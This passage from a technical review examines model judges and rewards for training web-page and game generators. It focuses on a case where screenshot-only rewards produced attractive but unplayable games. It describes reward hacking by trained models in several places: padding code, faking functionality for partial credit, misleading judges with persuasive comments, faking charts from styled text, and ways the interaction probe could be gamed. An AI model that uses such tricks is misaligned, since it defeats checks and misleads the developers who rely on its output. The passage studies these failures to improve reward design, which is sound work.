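Random guessing would agree about half the time if every pair had a winner. Adding the code to the video raised agreement for all three judges when they had a rubric, but lowered it for two of them when they didn't. Code may therefore help only when the judge has a rubric. With 50 cases, each case changes a judge's agreement rate by 2 percentage points, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

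The benchmark's headline figure of 96% agreement is for the best judge, Kimi-K2.5, when given code, video and a rubric. Kimi-K2.5 also judged the main ranking of 19 models, in which it ranked first, 0.65 points ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6. A slight bias toward pages it generated could explain a lead that small.

### One page at a time or in pairs

Scoring each page on its own gives a number that training can use directly. A GRPO group of 16 pages takes 16 judgments to score this way, whereas comparing every pair takes 120. Comparisons worked better than single scores when Yang and colleagues trained a model to copy designs. But a comparison doesn't show whether either page is good, which matters for rejection sampling with a minimum score, though not for GRPO.

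*Code Aesthetics with Agentic Reward Feedback* (Xiao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used single scores for training but used pairwise comparisons to check its judge against people. Ten people and a GPT judge each compared 200 pairs of pages. Two people agreed with each other 68.7% of the time on average, while the judge agreed with a person 80.9% of the time.

The judge may have agreed with people more often than they agreed with each other because it tended to give the majority view. If each person independently matches the majority view 81% of the time, two people agree about 69% of the time (0.81² + 0.19²), while a judge that always gives the majority view agrees with each of them 81% of the time. This calculation ignores ties, which the annotators could also choose, but it suggests that on these pairs the judge did about as well as the disagreement among people allowed.

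### With or without a rubric

Dai and colleagues score each page with a rubric of 32 to 248 yes-or-no checks, each covering a single visible property. The page's score is the share of checks it passes. Without a rubric, the judges gave inflated and similar scores to models of quite different quality, and ranked the models differently than they did with one.

Under GRPO the inflation cancels out, but the narrower spread makes the judge's random errors a larger part of what the model learns from.

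Rubrics also have drawbacks. Each brief needs its own, which another model usually writes, and the judge may ignore anything the rubric leaves out. Dai and colleagues allow only criteria that a viewer can check on the rendered page. This makes the checks less ambiguous, but it excludes faults that only a screen reader would expose.

More detailed instructions don't always make a model judge more accurate. When the Qwen Team refined the prompt for a judge of whole software projects, the share of tasks on which it picked the best candidate rose from 57.9% to 67.4% over four versions. A fifth version with many more rules lowered that share to 59.6%.

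### Why ranking models is easier than ranking pages

The Qwen Team tested its static rubric judge, which doesn't operate the page, on 671 web development tasks and eight models. The judge scores each item on a task's checklist from 0 to 10. The checklists average 25.9 items, of which 37.7% concern function, 19.0% content, 13.3% visual design and 12.9% layout. The rest cover user experience and technical quality.

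The team compared the results with human annotations, using two judge models and two versions of the prompt.

| Judge model | Prompt | Spearman's ρ | Kendall's τ | Battle agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | Default | 0.810 | 0.714 | 40.4% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | Strict | 0.810 | 0.714 | 41.4% |
| Qwen3.6-Max | Default | 0.905 | 0.786 | 34.2% |
| Qwen3.6-Max | Strict | 0.905 | 0.786 | 36.1% |

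The two correlations measure how closely a judge's ranking of the eight models matches the human ranking, where 1 is a perfect match. Eight models form 28 pairs. Kendall's τ is the number of pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by 28. A τ of 0.714 therefore means 24 correct pairs and 0.786 means 25, so the two judges' scores differ by only one pair.

The Qwen Team doesn't define battle agreement and gives only counts, such as 6,339 out of 15,698. A battle is probably a comparison of two models' pages for the same task, since 28 pairs of models on each of 671 tasks make 18,788 possible comparisons, and 15,698 is 84% of them. Agreement probably means that the judge and the human annotators reached the same verdict.

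Ties probably explain why agreement is only 34% to 41% when the judge ranks the models so well. If every battle had a winner, that would be worse than tossing a coin, but with three equally common verdicts (win, loss and tie), random guessing would agree a third of the time. The strict prompt spread the scores out, which should have produced fewer ties, and it raised agreement by 1 to 2 points. But without a definition of agreement, we can't tell how often the judge picked the worse page and how often it called a tie.

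A judge can rank models well but individual pages badly, because averaging scores over many pages removes much of its random error. Suppose one model's pages are always 2 points better than another's on a 100-point scale, and the judge's random error has a standard deviation of 15 points per page. The judge scores the better page higher only 54% of the time on a single task, but ranks the better model first 99% of the time when its scores are averaged over 671 tasks.

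Xiao and colleagues' benchmark shows a similar contrast. Its ranking of ten models puts 43 of the 45 pairs of models (96%) in the same order as Design Arena, a website where large numbers of people vote on designs (Kendall's τ = 0.91). Agreement on individual pairs of pages was lower, at 80.9%.

GRPO depends on the harder kind of ranking because it compares pages that one model wrote for one brief, which are usually closer in quality than pages by different models. It then converts the judge's scores into advantages without averaging them first. Random errors partly cancel over many updates, so a model can still learn from a noisy judge, only more slowly.

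Systematic errors don't cancel out. A judge that favours long code can still rank models correctly if better models tend to write more code. But when one model writes 16 pages for the same brief, the longest page isn't necessarily the best, and the judge starts to reward length regardless of quality.

The Qwen Team argues that reinforcement learning needs a judge that orders candidates consistently and gives them clearly different scores, since uniformly low scores leave the model with almost nothing to learn from. The team measured how well judges ordered software projects within each task by comparing their scores with the results of software tests. The best judge, Claude Opus 4.7, had a τ of 0.579, equivalent to ordering about 79% of pairs correctly if there were no ties. The team had chosen projects that differed widely in quality. A comparable figure for web pages would be better evidence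 of a judge's fitness for GRPO than a correlation over eight models.

### Longer code for a higher score

In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team reports the clearest case of a model exploiting a page judge during training, in which the generated code kept getting longer. The team ran reinforcement learning with three kinds of judge and plotted code length and the scores on training and test tasks. The visual and hybrid judges were static, working from fixed screenshots and source code. The team doesn't explain how these two differ, but the hybrid judge presumably combines screenshots and source code. The interactive judge also assessed what happened when a script operated the page.

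With the static judges, the amount of CSS and JavaScript (the code behind a page's behaviour) kept growing. With the interactive judge, the length stayed stable and the test score was higher than with either static judge. The team describes the curves without giving numbers, so the size of the effect isn't clear.

A better page may need more code, so longer code isn't proof of reward hacking. The lower test scores are stronger evidence that the extra code was padding, but the team doesn't say who or what scored the test tasks. If the interactive judge did, the comparison favoured the model trained against that judge.

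The static rubric judge's prompt suggests one way that extra code could raise a model's score, assuming the training runs used something similar. About ten of the 26 items on an average checklist concern function, which the judge mostly can't check from screenshots. Under the prompt, the judge has to verify dynamic behaviour from the code, but it never runs that code. A model can therefore earn points by writing code that looks like a working search filter.

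Writing the filter raises the page's score even if the judge notices that it is broken. Under the default prompt, a feature that exists but doesn't work gets 2 to 5 points out of 10, while a missing feature gets 0 or 1, even though a broken control may well be worse for a user than none. If all items count equally, ten broken features at 4 points each add 15 points out of 100 to the page's score.

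Without partial credit, the judge would give every attempt the same score early in training, when hardly any page has a working filter. The strict prompt also keeps partial credit, but adds an instruction to look for missing event bindings and other errors in the code. This prompt lowered the scores and spread them out but didn't change the ranking of the eight models.

The Qwen Team says the interactive judge resists reward hacking because it bases its reward on the running page rather than the source code. That can't be the whole explanation, because the judge also receives the source code. More likely, the judge disregards the code behind a button when a recording shows that the button does nothing.

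### Weaknesses that could make this possible

Three studies have measured weaknesses in vision-language judges that could contribute to such behaviour. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) studied judges choosing between two answers to a question about an image. *MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) removed or replaced the image. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) kept the answers the same but added explanations. None tested web pages or trained a model against the judge.

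| Weakness | Source | Material | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher scores for longer code | *The Verification Horizon* | Web pages | Training |
| Inflated scores without a rubric | Dai and colleagues | Web pages | Tests only |
| Preference for informative but wrong answers | Zou and colleagues | Questions about images | Tests only |
| Neglect of the image | Lee and colleagues, Zou and colleagues | General images | Tests only |
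| More acceptance after a plausible explanation | Cai and colleagues | Medical images, charts and other pictures | Tests only |

Zou and colleagues call an answer informative if it adds explanations, facts or examples to a minimal reply. In one of their cases, the question is what a park is called, and the picture doesn't reveal the name. One answer correctly states that the name isn't visible. The other gives an invented name that is supposedly inscribed on a bench. The judge picks the second answer, although the same model answers correctly when asked the question directly.

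On one benchmark, judges were 41 to 59 percentage points less accurate when the more informative answer was wrong than when it was right. GPT-4o had the 59-point gap and an overall accuracy of 66%. The more informative answer was wrong in 32% of cases, so GPT-4o's accuracy was roughly 85% when that answer was right and 26% when it was wrong, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

Penalizing long answers wouldn't fully solve this. When Zou and colleagues made the two answers equally long, GPT-4o's gap shrank only from 59.0 to 44.6 points. They got better results by having the judge first write a corrected answer based on the image, then compare both candidates with it. A page judge could do something similar by listing what it can see working before it reads the code, though nobody in these studies tried that.

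In the same experiments, removing the image lowered the judges' accuracy by at most about 4 points, and it slightly raised accuracy for two judges on one benchmark. Lee and colleagues tested 26 judges for this neglect of the image. They had each judge score an answer from 1 to 10, then score it again with a black image in place of the original, and measured the drop as a share of the largest possible drop. GPT-5.1's scores fell by only 19% of the possible amount, so an answer that first scored 10 would typically still get about 8.3. Gemini 3 Pro's fell by 91% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 68%.

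When an unrelated picture replaced the original, the figures were 30% for GPT-5.1 and 96% for each of the other two. Whether a judge neglects the image therefore depends on the judge, and newer ones may behave differently. A builder can run the same check on a page judge by pairing one page's code with another page's screenshot and seeing whether the score falls.

Explanations can also make a judge more lenient. The 14 judges that Cai and colleagues tested rejected 42.4% of wrong answers that came without an explanation. A plain justification lowered the rejection rate by 12.7 points, step-by-step reasoning by 13.8 and deliberately persuasive text by 12.5. Generic text that didn't support the particular answer had no such effect. Two of the six proprietary judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, instead rejected more wrong answers when an explanation was present.

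The judges also rejected fewer correct answers, so their overall accuracy fell by less than 2 points. They had become more likely to accept any answer, correct or incorrect, with no clear change in their ability to distinguish the two.

Under GRPO, this matters only when some pages in a group have more convincing explanations than others. If a page scores a few points higher because of a code comment describing a filter that updates the results live, training makes such comments more common whether or not the filter works. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores for wrong answers rose by about 0.14 with a separate explanation and by 0.20 to 0.23 when the answer and explanation formed a single text, which is closer to the case of code with comments.

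Telling the judges to be conservative increased their rejection of wrong answers by 25% on average, compared with explanations alone. The effect ranged from a gain of 22.7 points for one judge to a loss of 1.0 point for another.

How well these results apply to web pages depends on what the judge sees. In all three studies, the judge assesses a text, with an image as the evidence. A judge that reads a page's code alongside its screenshot is in a similar position, because the code can contain claims that the screenshot doesn't support. A judge that sees only the screenshot can't be misled by the code, but it can still read claims printed on the page.

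### A judge-based reward with reported gains

Training against a model judge can still produce better pages. Xiao and colleagues trained two models called AesCoder, with 4 and 7 billion parameters, first by imitation and then with GRPO on groups of eight pages. Their reward is

r = 0.1 × r_exec + 0.8 × r_static + 0.1 × r_interact

The first term is 1 if the syntax check passes and −1 if it fails. For the second, GPT-5 scores a full-page screenshot, with up to 40 points for following the brief, 30 for appearance and readability, and 30 for structure. For the third, a GUI agent based on GPT-4o tries up to three controls and counts how many respond correctly.

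The formula doesn't show how these different scales are made comparable. If the last two terms each run from 0 to 1, a screenshot score 12.5 points higher out of 100 is enough to offset the failure of every control on the page.

Xiao and colleagues compared the full reward with a simpler one, in which a judge scored the same three qualities from the code alone.

| Training | 4B screenshot score | 4B working interactions | 7B screenshot score | 7B working interactions |
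|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 78.1 | 0.62 | 78.5 | 0.70 |
| GRPO, code-only judge | 79.0 | 0.71 | 78.2 | 0.72 |
| GRPO, full reward | 81.9 | 1.04 | 81.2 | 0.94 |

The code-only judge hardly helped, while the full reward improved both appearance and function. This fits the low agreement that Dai and colleagues found for judges reading only code without a rubric. But the code-only version leaves out the screenshots, the syntax check and the GUI agent, so we can't tell which of them made the difference. Working interactions increased even though appearance had by far the largest weight in the reward, whereas they would have decreased if the model had traded function for looks.

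These scores come from the same judges that supplied the reward. GPT-5 also chose the better-looking of two candidate pages for each website example in the imitation stage. A model could therefore score higher on this benchmark by learning GPT-5's preferences, including any that people don't share. The smaller AesCoder's screenshots scored 81.9, slightly above GPT-5's 81.0, although GPT-5's pages had more working interactions (1.37 against 1.04). The reward rose steadily during training, which Xiao and colleagues take as a sign that the feedback was informative, but it would also rise if the model were hacking it.

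The human evaluation is more independent. On 100 briefs, people preferred AesCoder's pages to those of two larger open models in over 55% of comparisons, and in nearly half of comparisons with Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5. The high scores are therefore unlikely to have come mainly from tricks that only a model judge would reward.

It doesn't show how much reinforcement learning contributed, though. After imitation alone, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 78.1 on its screenshots, above the 69.4 and 73.7 of the two open models that people liked less, so people might have preferred its pages even then. Xiao and colleagues didn't ask people to compare pages from before and after reinforcement learning, which would have tested the judge's contribution directly.

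## A documented case: games that looked finished and could not be played

In August 2026, a team from the company CogEvol and Tsinghua University published the clearest controlled example so far of an interface generator whose training made its pages stop working. *CogEvol* describes two models, with 4 and 27 billion parameters, that turn a course brief into a slide or an interactive web page for students. Each model writes the whole page in one pass and cannot test or correct it. There are six types of page: simulations, diagrams, games, code playgrounds, 3D visualizations and structured learning pages.

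Both models first learned from examples, then went through reinforcement learning on slides and finally on interactive pages. The trouble arose in the last stage.

The team already had evidence that finished-looking pages often don't work. While collecting examples for the first stage, it tested 117,309 pages from its production service by opening them in a browser, and 21.7% crashed on loading, lacked required controls or had controls that did nothing. Another model rewrote the failed pages, and most of the rewrites used as training examples had passed the same test. But the reward for the last stage did not include any such test.

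### More practice, worse games

The original reward was based entirely on static images of the page. One judge rated the page's appearance, another rated its content, and further checks compared the desktop version with the tablet and phone versions.

The team trained the 4-billion-parameter model against this kind of reward three times. The first run included few games, and the game score didn't change. The second concentrated on other weak page types and improved them, by 9.8 points for code playgrounds and 5.1 for 3D pages. (A bug in the test program, which sent the model a general template instead of the topic, had made the total gain from these two runs look like 11.6 points. It was really 4.8.)

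In the third run, games made up a third of the training batch, more than any other page type. The game score fell by 12.1 points, while scores rose for the other types the team had emphasized.

The score fell as the model trained on more game briefs, so too little training couldn't explain the problem, and the team looked at the reward. Each GRPO group compared eight games written for the same brief by how they looked, so code that handled the player's input or kept score earned nothing unless it changed the screenshot. Each additional game brief therefore pushed the model further towards attractive opening screens, whether or not the games worked. Jiang and colleagues had warned in April 2026 that relying only on visual rewards might constrain a page's logic too little, but they didn't test this on games.

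### Changing only the reward

The team then added an interaction probe and a gate to the reward. The probe is a script that operates the page and records whether anything changes, and the gate gives a completely unresponsive page a score of zero. The team retrained the 4-billion-parameter model from the same checkpoint, with the same data and schedule. This time the game score rose by 5.8 points instead of falling by 12.1. The score for 3D pages rose by 15.9 points, and the overall score for interactive pages rose from 54.2 to 61.7.

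The shared starting checkpoint scored 54.2, so the 7.5-point rise is the gain over that checkpoint, not the difference between the two rewards. The team doesn't give an overall score for the 4-billion-parameter model trained with the old reward.

It does give game scores for both model sizes, all measured with the new reward on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Before training on pages | After training with the old reward | After training with the new reward |
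|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 48.0 | 37.3 | 54.5 |
| 27 billion parameters | 54.6 | 18.8 | 57.6 |

For the smaller model, these scores imply changes of −10.7 and +6.5, which differ slightly from the −12.1 and +5.8 in the team's account. The earlier figures may come from a different version of the scorer. The gap between the two rewards is about 17 or 18 points either way.

The larger model's collapse was far worse. Its games lost 35.8 points under the new scoring but only 9.7 under the old judge's. If the games that still worked scored as well as the starting model's average game, roughly two-thirds of the test games must have scored zero.

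An overall average wouldn't have revealed this either. Only 60 of the 500 test pages are games, so the 27-billion-parameter model's average fell only from 60.5 to 59.6. On the other 440 pages, the model trained with the old reward scored slightly higher than the one trained with the new reward (65.1 against 64.5, weighting the published scores by page count). On code playgrounds, it scored 59.1 and the new-reward model scored 53.6. The team isn't sure how much of that difference comes from better pages and how much from the new reward's stricter grading of code.

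### How the probe tests a page

The probe uses Playwright, a tool for controlling a browser from a script. It finds the page's buttons, sliders, menus, drawing areas and draggable items, operates those it can, and records what changes.

The first version of the probe compared the page's visible text and layout before and after each action. This works for ordinary pages, but simulations often draw everything on a canvas, whose contents aren't separate elements in the DOM, so the probe missed changes there. If such a page also had a ticking clock outside the canvas, the probe would record the clock's change as a response to the click, even when the canvas hadn't responded.

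The current version monitors the drawing commands instead. For every shape or image drawn on the canvas, it records the type of command, the position and the colour. It works in four steps:

1. It presses anything that looks like a start button and steps through any guided walkthrough to the end. Many simulations show an empty canvas until someone starts them, so this also gives the visual judges a fair screenshot.
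2. It leaves the page alone for a fixed time and notes which drawing commands appear without any input.
3. It operates the remaining controls and looks for commands that weren't there before, after subtracting the ones that appeared on their own.
4. It combines four measurements into one score: the number of event listeners (pieces of code waiting for input), the number of new drawing commands, the share of controls that responded, and any activity in 3D graphics, which it checks by comparing pixels.

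Some controls are too difficult for a script to use, such as cards that must be dragged into the right slots, which requires understanding the text on the cards. The probe skips these controls and excludes them from the response rate, so a good game doesn't lose points because the script can't play it.

This exclusion is fair to individual games, but a model might exploit it by learning to favour drag-and-drop games, whose faults the probe can't detect. A simpler trick would be to raise the count of event listeners by adding ones that do nothing. The probe also treats any visible change as a response, so a quiz that highlights the chosen answer but never shows whether it is right could pass. The team doesn't report any of these tricks.

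A model that understood the page could catch more of them, but the team says a general web agent takes from five minutes to tens of minutes per page. The probe and judges together scored a batch of 64 pages in about 55 seconds for the smaller model and about 81 seconds for the larger one, whose pages were longer.

### Why the reward needed a gate

The new reward turns each kind of fault into a number from 0 (no fault) to 1 (completely faulty), takes a weighted average and subtracts it from 1:

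R = 1 − (0.4v + 0.3c + 0.1t + 0.1m + 0.3i) / 1.2

Here v stands for visual faults, c for content, t for problems on tablets, m for problems on mobile phones, and i for interaction. The formula divides by 1.2 because the weights add up to 1.2.

Suppose a game looks perfect on every device and has perfect content, but none of its controls work. Its only fault is i = 1, so its reward is 1 − 0.3/1.2 = 0.75. A game that works fully but has faults of 0.4 in each of the other categories gets 1 − 0.36/1.2 = 0.70. The unplayable game scores higher even though the reward measures interaction, and it would outscore any fully working game whose other faults average more than a third.

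A larger weight for interaction would narrow the gap only slowly. The score of a game that looks perfect but cannot be played would fall to 0.5 only if interaction's weight were raised to 0.9, as much as all the other categories combined.

The gate instead gives a page zero, regardless of its other scores, in any of four situations:

- The probe operated every control it could, and nothing changed.
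- A simulation's canvas is still blank after the probe has pressed its start button.
- The canvas is blank on a tablet or phone.
- A game has only one control that the probe can operate, and that control never changes the page. This is typically a title screen with a dead start button.

In a group of one dead game scoring 0.75 and seven working games scoring 0.70, the gate changes the dead game's advantage from +2.65 to −2.65.

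Since the team introduced the probe and the gate together, the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. The calculation above suggests that the probe's score alone wouldn't have eliminated dead games with excellent graphics. But it might have helped with games in which only some controls fail, which the gate mostly ignores.

### Recalibrating the visual judges

A separate problem was that the judges of appearance and content gave high marks to almost everything. On 500 pages from the 27-billion-parameter model before the team trained it, the content judge gave an average of 4.88 out of 5 for scientific correctness and full marks to 91% of the pages. Such uniformly high scores give GRPO little to learn from.

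The team rewrote the judges' instructions to describe what a page needs to earn each mark. It chose between drafts partly by how their scores were distributed across a set of test pages. With the new instructions, the average for scientific correctness fell to 3.54, and only 3% of pages got full marks.

Lower marks aren't necessarily more accurate, so the team compared the scores with human ratings of 128 pages. Two models had each generated eight pages for each of eight briefs. Each rating, from 0 to 5, covered appearance, interaction, teaching value and correctness together.

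| What produced the score | Instructions | Spearman's ρ | Pearson's r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance and content judges | Old | 0.672 | 0.609 |
| Appearance and content judges | New | 0.741 | 0.715 |
| Full reward with probe and gate | Old | 0.711 | 0.620 |
| Full reward with probe and gate | New | 0.749 | 0.675 |

Pearson's r measures how closely the scores follow a straight line. The new instructions raised it as well as Spearman's ρ.

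These correlations probably overstate how well the reward works in training. The 128 pages include weak pages from a small model and strong ones from a large model, and telling those apart is easier than ranking eight pages by one model for the same brief. The team had the data to measure agreement within each group of eight but reports only the combined figure. It also chose among draft instructions by how well they agreed with people, which would make the final figure slightly too high if it used the same pages to calculate that figure.

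Stricter judging of screenshots doesn't seem to be what fixed the games. The team says it had already rebuilt the judge and lowered its scores by about 25 points before the run in which the games got worse. If that rebuild included the new instructions, the strict judge was already in use when the games got worse.

### Pages that people gave some credit

The gate scored 18 of the 128 pages zero. The human rater scored 13 of those 18 above zero because they loaded without errors and showed a complete interface, even though nothing happened when a user tried to operate it.

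The size of this disagreement is unclear. The team reports that human ratings of the gated pages averaged 0.32 out of 5, which would mean the rater also thought they were nearly worthless. But it also says the gap between the reward and the rater was larger on these pages than the overall gap of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. That makes sense only if the 0.32 is also on the 0-to-1 scale, equivalent to 1.6 out of 5. The gated pages would then have been rated higher than the average page, which was rated 0.25.

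The second interpretation fits the correlations better. Pearson's r fell from 0.715 to 0.675 when the team used the full reward, which gives these pages zero, and the team attributes most of the drop to them. If the rater had considered the pages nearly worthless, scoring them zero should have raised r.

The team accepts this disagreement on purpose. A person grading a finished page can reasonably give some credit for a good explanation or a clear diagram. During training, however, any reward for unresponsive pages encourages the model to produce more of them. The gate is meant to remove that incentive, even if the resulting score is a poor measure of how good a particular page is.

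This reasoning is convincing for games, which are useless if nobody can play them. It is weaker for a diagram that teaches its subject well but has one dead button, because the gate would give it the same score as an empty page. The gate also makes errors more serious. If the probe wrongly classifies a page as dead, the page loses its entire score, whereas an error in the weighted score lowers it by at most 0.25.

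### How strong the evidence is

The 4-billion-parameter comparison is unusually clean because only the reward changed, and the 27-billion-parameter pair shows the same pattern. Another run on the smaller model, using the new reward and a mix of slides and pages, raised the game score from 48.0 to 53.6. Game scores rose in all three runs with the new reward and fell in both old-reward runs for which the team gives rescored results.

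Each of these figures comes from a single training run, tested on 60 games. If the scores of individual games have a standard deviation of about 30 points, which is plausible when some games score zero, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 5.5 points. The gaps of 17 and 39 points between the old and new rewards are then far too large to come from chance variation in the games the models wrote, but such variation could easily explain the gains of 6.5 and 3.0 points over the starting checkpoints. The experiment therefore gives much better evidence that the old reward damaged games than that the new one improved them.

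The scoring is also circular, because the new reward is used to train one model in each pair and then to evaluate both. A model trained against the probe might learn to satisfy it without making its games more enjoyable or even playable. The best protection against this is to have people try the pages.

The team twice generated complete courses and graded every interactive page by hand. They first tested an earlier build trained with the old reward, then the final 27-billion-parameter model.

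| Result | Old reward, 24 pages | New reward, 30 pages |
|---|---|---|
| Fully usable | 14 (58.3%) | 20 (66.7%) |
| Partly usable | 4 (16.7%) | 7 (23.3%) |
| Unusable | 6 (25.0%) | 3 (10.0%) |

The share of unusable pages fell from 25% (6 of 24) to 10% (3 of 30), but with so few pages, the improvement could be due to chance. If both builds were equally prone to failure, a difference at least this unlikely would occur with a probability of about 0.16 (Fisher's exact test). The number of pages that testers couldn't get into at all fell from 2 to 0, for which the same test gives about 0.19. Reliably detecting a real drop from 25% to 10% would take around 100 pages per round.

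The briefs also differed between the rounds, so one set may have been easier. The team acknowledges both problems and calls the results directional.

The second round of games is more informative. Testers could play all eight. If two-thirds of the new model's games had been unplayable, as the probe's scores suggest for the old one, the chance of all eight being playable would have been about 1 in 6,600. Eight games are too few to rule out a failure rate of 20% or even 30%, though, and the team doesn't say how many games the first round contained or how many worked.

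Some faults persisted across both rounds, including pages that mixed two languages (6 of 24, then 4 of 30) and overlapping elements. The team notes that the reward doesn't penalize either. This slightly supports the team's explanation, since the clearest improvement was in the one thing the team had started to measure.

Nobody outside the team has repeated the experiment. CogEvol has released the weights of the final 4-billion-parameter model, so outsiders can test whether its games work. But they can't check the comparison itself without the test briefs, the judge instructions and the models trained with the old reward, none of which the team has released.

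Chi, Hsu and colleagues (2026) ran the nearest independent test, reported in *Interaction-as-a-Judge*. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model twice, once with a reward model that read the page's code and once with one that received a recording of a script operating the page. The second version wrote 35.7% less code than the first, and 11.5% of its pages failed to build, compared with 18.7% for the first. However, they left games out of the training because their script was bad at playing them, and they didn't test a reward model that looked at screenshots. Their result supports the general idea of judging pages by operating them, but it doesn't show whether the collapse in games would happen again elsewhere.

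They did study games separately, using 412 manually checked requirements, such as whether the player can stand on a platform. A judge that only inspected the code identified 63.0% of the broken requirements, and one that also played the game identified 71.1%. So even the judge that played missed more than a quarter of them, and CogEvol's probe, which doesn't account for the rules, presumably misses more.

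### When the reward favours function instead

Rewarding function over appearance can also make games worse. *Catalyzing Interactive HTML Generation Capabilities via High-Fidelity Reinforcement Learning* describes a model trained mainly on small browser games, with a reward from a GUI agent and a judge that assessed how each game played. On a separate benchmark of mini-games, the model's functionality score rose from 56.1 to 60.5, while its appearance score fell from 81.5 to 71.3. The model had learned to simplify its graphics and leave out features, which made the remaining interactions easier to verify.

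This reward included ratings of the screenshots, but the judge tended to overlook uglier graphics when the game worked better. Comparing each game with a stronger model's reference page, and subtracting points if the game looked clearly worse, brought appearance back to 82.3. But functionality fell to 58.2, losing about half of its earlier gain.

Three of the senior researchers also worked on *CogEvol*, so this isn't an outside replication. But the model and reward are different, and the benchmark uses its own scorer, which avoids the circularity in the CogEvol scores.

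### An unmeasured property

The CogEvol episode is best described as reward hacking in which a property the score doesn't measure gets worse. The old reward rated only pictures, which can't show whether a game responds to its player. The loss was large, appeared at both model sizes, and reversed when the reward changed, so random noise in the judges can't explain it.

The case for an exploited flaw is weaker. If the model had exploited one, we would expect its game score to rise under the old judge, but the larger model's score fell by 9.7 points. One version is still plausible, because the content judge rated how well a page followed its brief. If the brief asked for a playable game and the judge gave credit for a convincing start button, the reward did measure playability, but badly. The pattern in the games differs from the same team's work on slides, where the model faked charts out of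 styled text to avoid the rules for real ones.

The team's explanation also doesn't easily account for the drop in scores under the old judge, which the team doesn't discuss. A model that gives up playability to improve its graphics should at least score higher on graphics. Perhaps training on the other page types made the games look worse too, or the judge used for testing differed from the reward used in training.

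The damage fits the result that Skalse and colleagues cite from *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021). The paper also proves that if the optimization converges, everything the score omits ends up at its minimum. This applies to games only to the extent that graphics and working controls compete for the model's limited output. The other page types didn't collapse this way, perhaps because diagrams and learning pages contain less interactive code.

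*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluating language models, counts neglect of unmeasured qualities as a kind of reward hacking. The games probably also meet Laidlaw and colleagues' stricter definition, since they were far worse than the starting model's, and the judges' scores had agreed reasonably well with people's judgments on pages from untrained models. The larger model lost only 0.9 points on interactive pages as a whole, so a developer applying that definition to the overall average would have had little reason to look at the games.

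## Requiring that the page builds, renders and fits

CogEvol's gate gives a score of zero to pages that don't respond to a user. Most training systems start with the simpler requirements that the code builds, the browser displays something, and the content fits. A program can check these without a model judge, usually within seconds.

Each check rules out one kind of broken page, but none requires the page to be good. The table lists the checks in the order a script would run them.

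| Check | What it catches | How a useless page can pass |
|---|---|---|
| The code parses | Malformed files | Any short, well-formed file |
| It builds | Missing packages, invalid code | A component that draws nothing |
| It loads without errors | Scripts that crash at the start | A page with no scripts |
| The screenshot isn't blank | Pages that draw nothing | A heading or a patterned background |
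| Elements have sensible sizes and positions | Overlaps, lopsided layouts | A few evenly spaced boxes |
| Nothing overflows | Content that runs off the page | Code that hides whatever doesn't fit |
| It works at several screen widths | Layouts that break on a phone | One short column of text |

How much the first check catches depends on the format. Browsers repair faulty HTML instead of rejecting it, so almost any text passes as a web page. Formats such as JSON are stricter, and a strict check can reject good work. The slides in *CogEvol* are JSON files that list elements and their coordinates. Before training, the larger base model wrote valid JSON for 118 of 120 briefs, but none of the slides rendered because the model had made up names for the elements' properties. After a program translated the names, 118 slides rendered. Their content scored 91.7 out of 100 and their layout 41.5. A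 reward of zero for every slide would have hidden that difference.

The last check usually compares a page with itself at different screen sizes. CogEvol compares the desktop page with its tablet and phone versions and looks for content that disappears, overlaps or scales wrongly. A nearly empty desktop page can pass easily because it has little content that could fail in these ways.

### No reward without a valid screenshot

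Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReLook*, made rendering a condition for any reward. They trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on front-end tasks. For each page, a browser without network access takes three screenshots, one after the page loads and two at one-second intervals after that. A vision-language model scores them together with the code and the brief. If any screenshot is invalid, for example because the page timed out, the reward is zero.

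This rule guards against code that looks plausible but doesn't run, which a judge that also reads the code might reward. But as Li and colleagues describe it, the rule doesn't exclude blank pages. A screenshot of an empty window is still valid, so the judge has to give it a low score.

The share of valid renders rose from about 40% at the start of training to about 80% at the end. Li and colleagues attribute this partly to their prompts, which told the model to write code that a browser can run. Their ablation, a series of runs that adds the parts of the method one at a time, is better evidence of what the rule contributed. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was not the judge used in training, scored the results.

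| Training of the 7-billion-parameter model | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 21.59 |
| Judge's score as the reward | 24.89 |
| Plus zero for invalid screenshots | 25.84 |
| Plus the rule on accepting revisions | 27.88 |

The rule on screenshots added about 1 point, compared with 3.3 for the judge's score. The rule matters more as a safeguard than as a source of improvement.

ReLook's models can request feedback on a draft and then revise it, but some revisions scored lower than the draft. Li and colleagues first gave these revisions a negative reward, and the model avoided the penalty by revising less often. They then replaced the penalty with a rule that accepts a revision only if it scores higher than the best version so far. Otherwise the model tries again, up to ten times, and keeps the best version if every attempt fails.

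Under this rule, the scores of accepted versions always rise, but the pages don't necessarily improve. Suppose ten revisions are exactly as good as the draft, and the judge's scores differ only by chance. The draft would score highest only 1 time in 11, so at least one revision would outscore it 91% of the time. Li and colleagues neither require a minimum improvement nor score the winner a second time, either of which would reduce this problem.

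Other evidence suggests that much of the overall gain is real. Five people compared the fully trained 7-billion-parameter model's pages with the untrained model's on 100 tasks. Most preferred the trained model on 50 tasks and the untrained one on 20. On a benchmark of functional tests, the pass rate rose from 65% to 67.5% with the full method, but fell to 63.25% when the judge's score was the only reward.

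Whether a page counts as rendered also depends on the browser's settings. Li and colleagues say that their browser blocks scripts written directly into the page. Taken literally, this would disable the scripts in most single-file pages, and training would favour pages that look right without them, unless the system first moved the scripts into separate files.

### Apps that compile and show nothing

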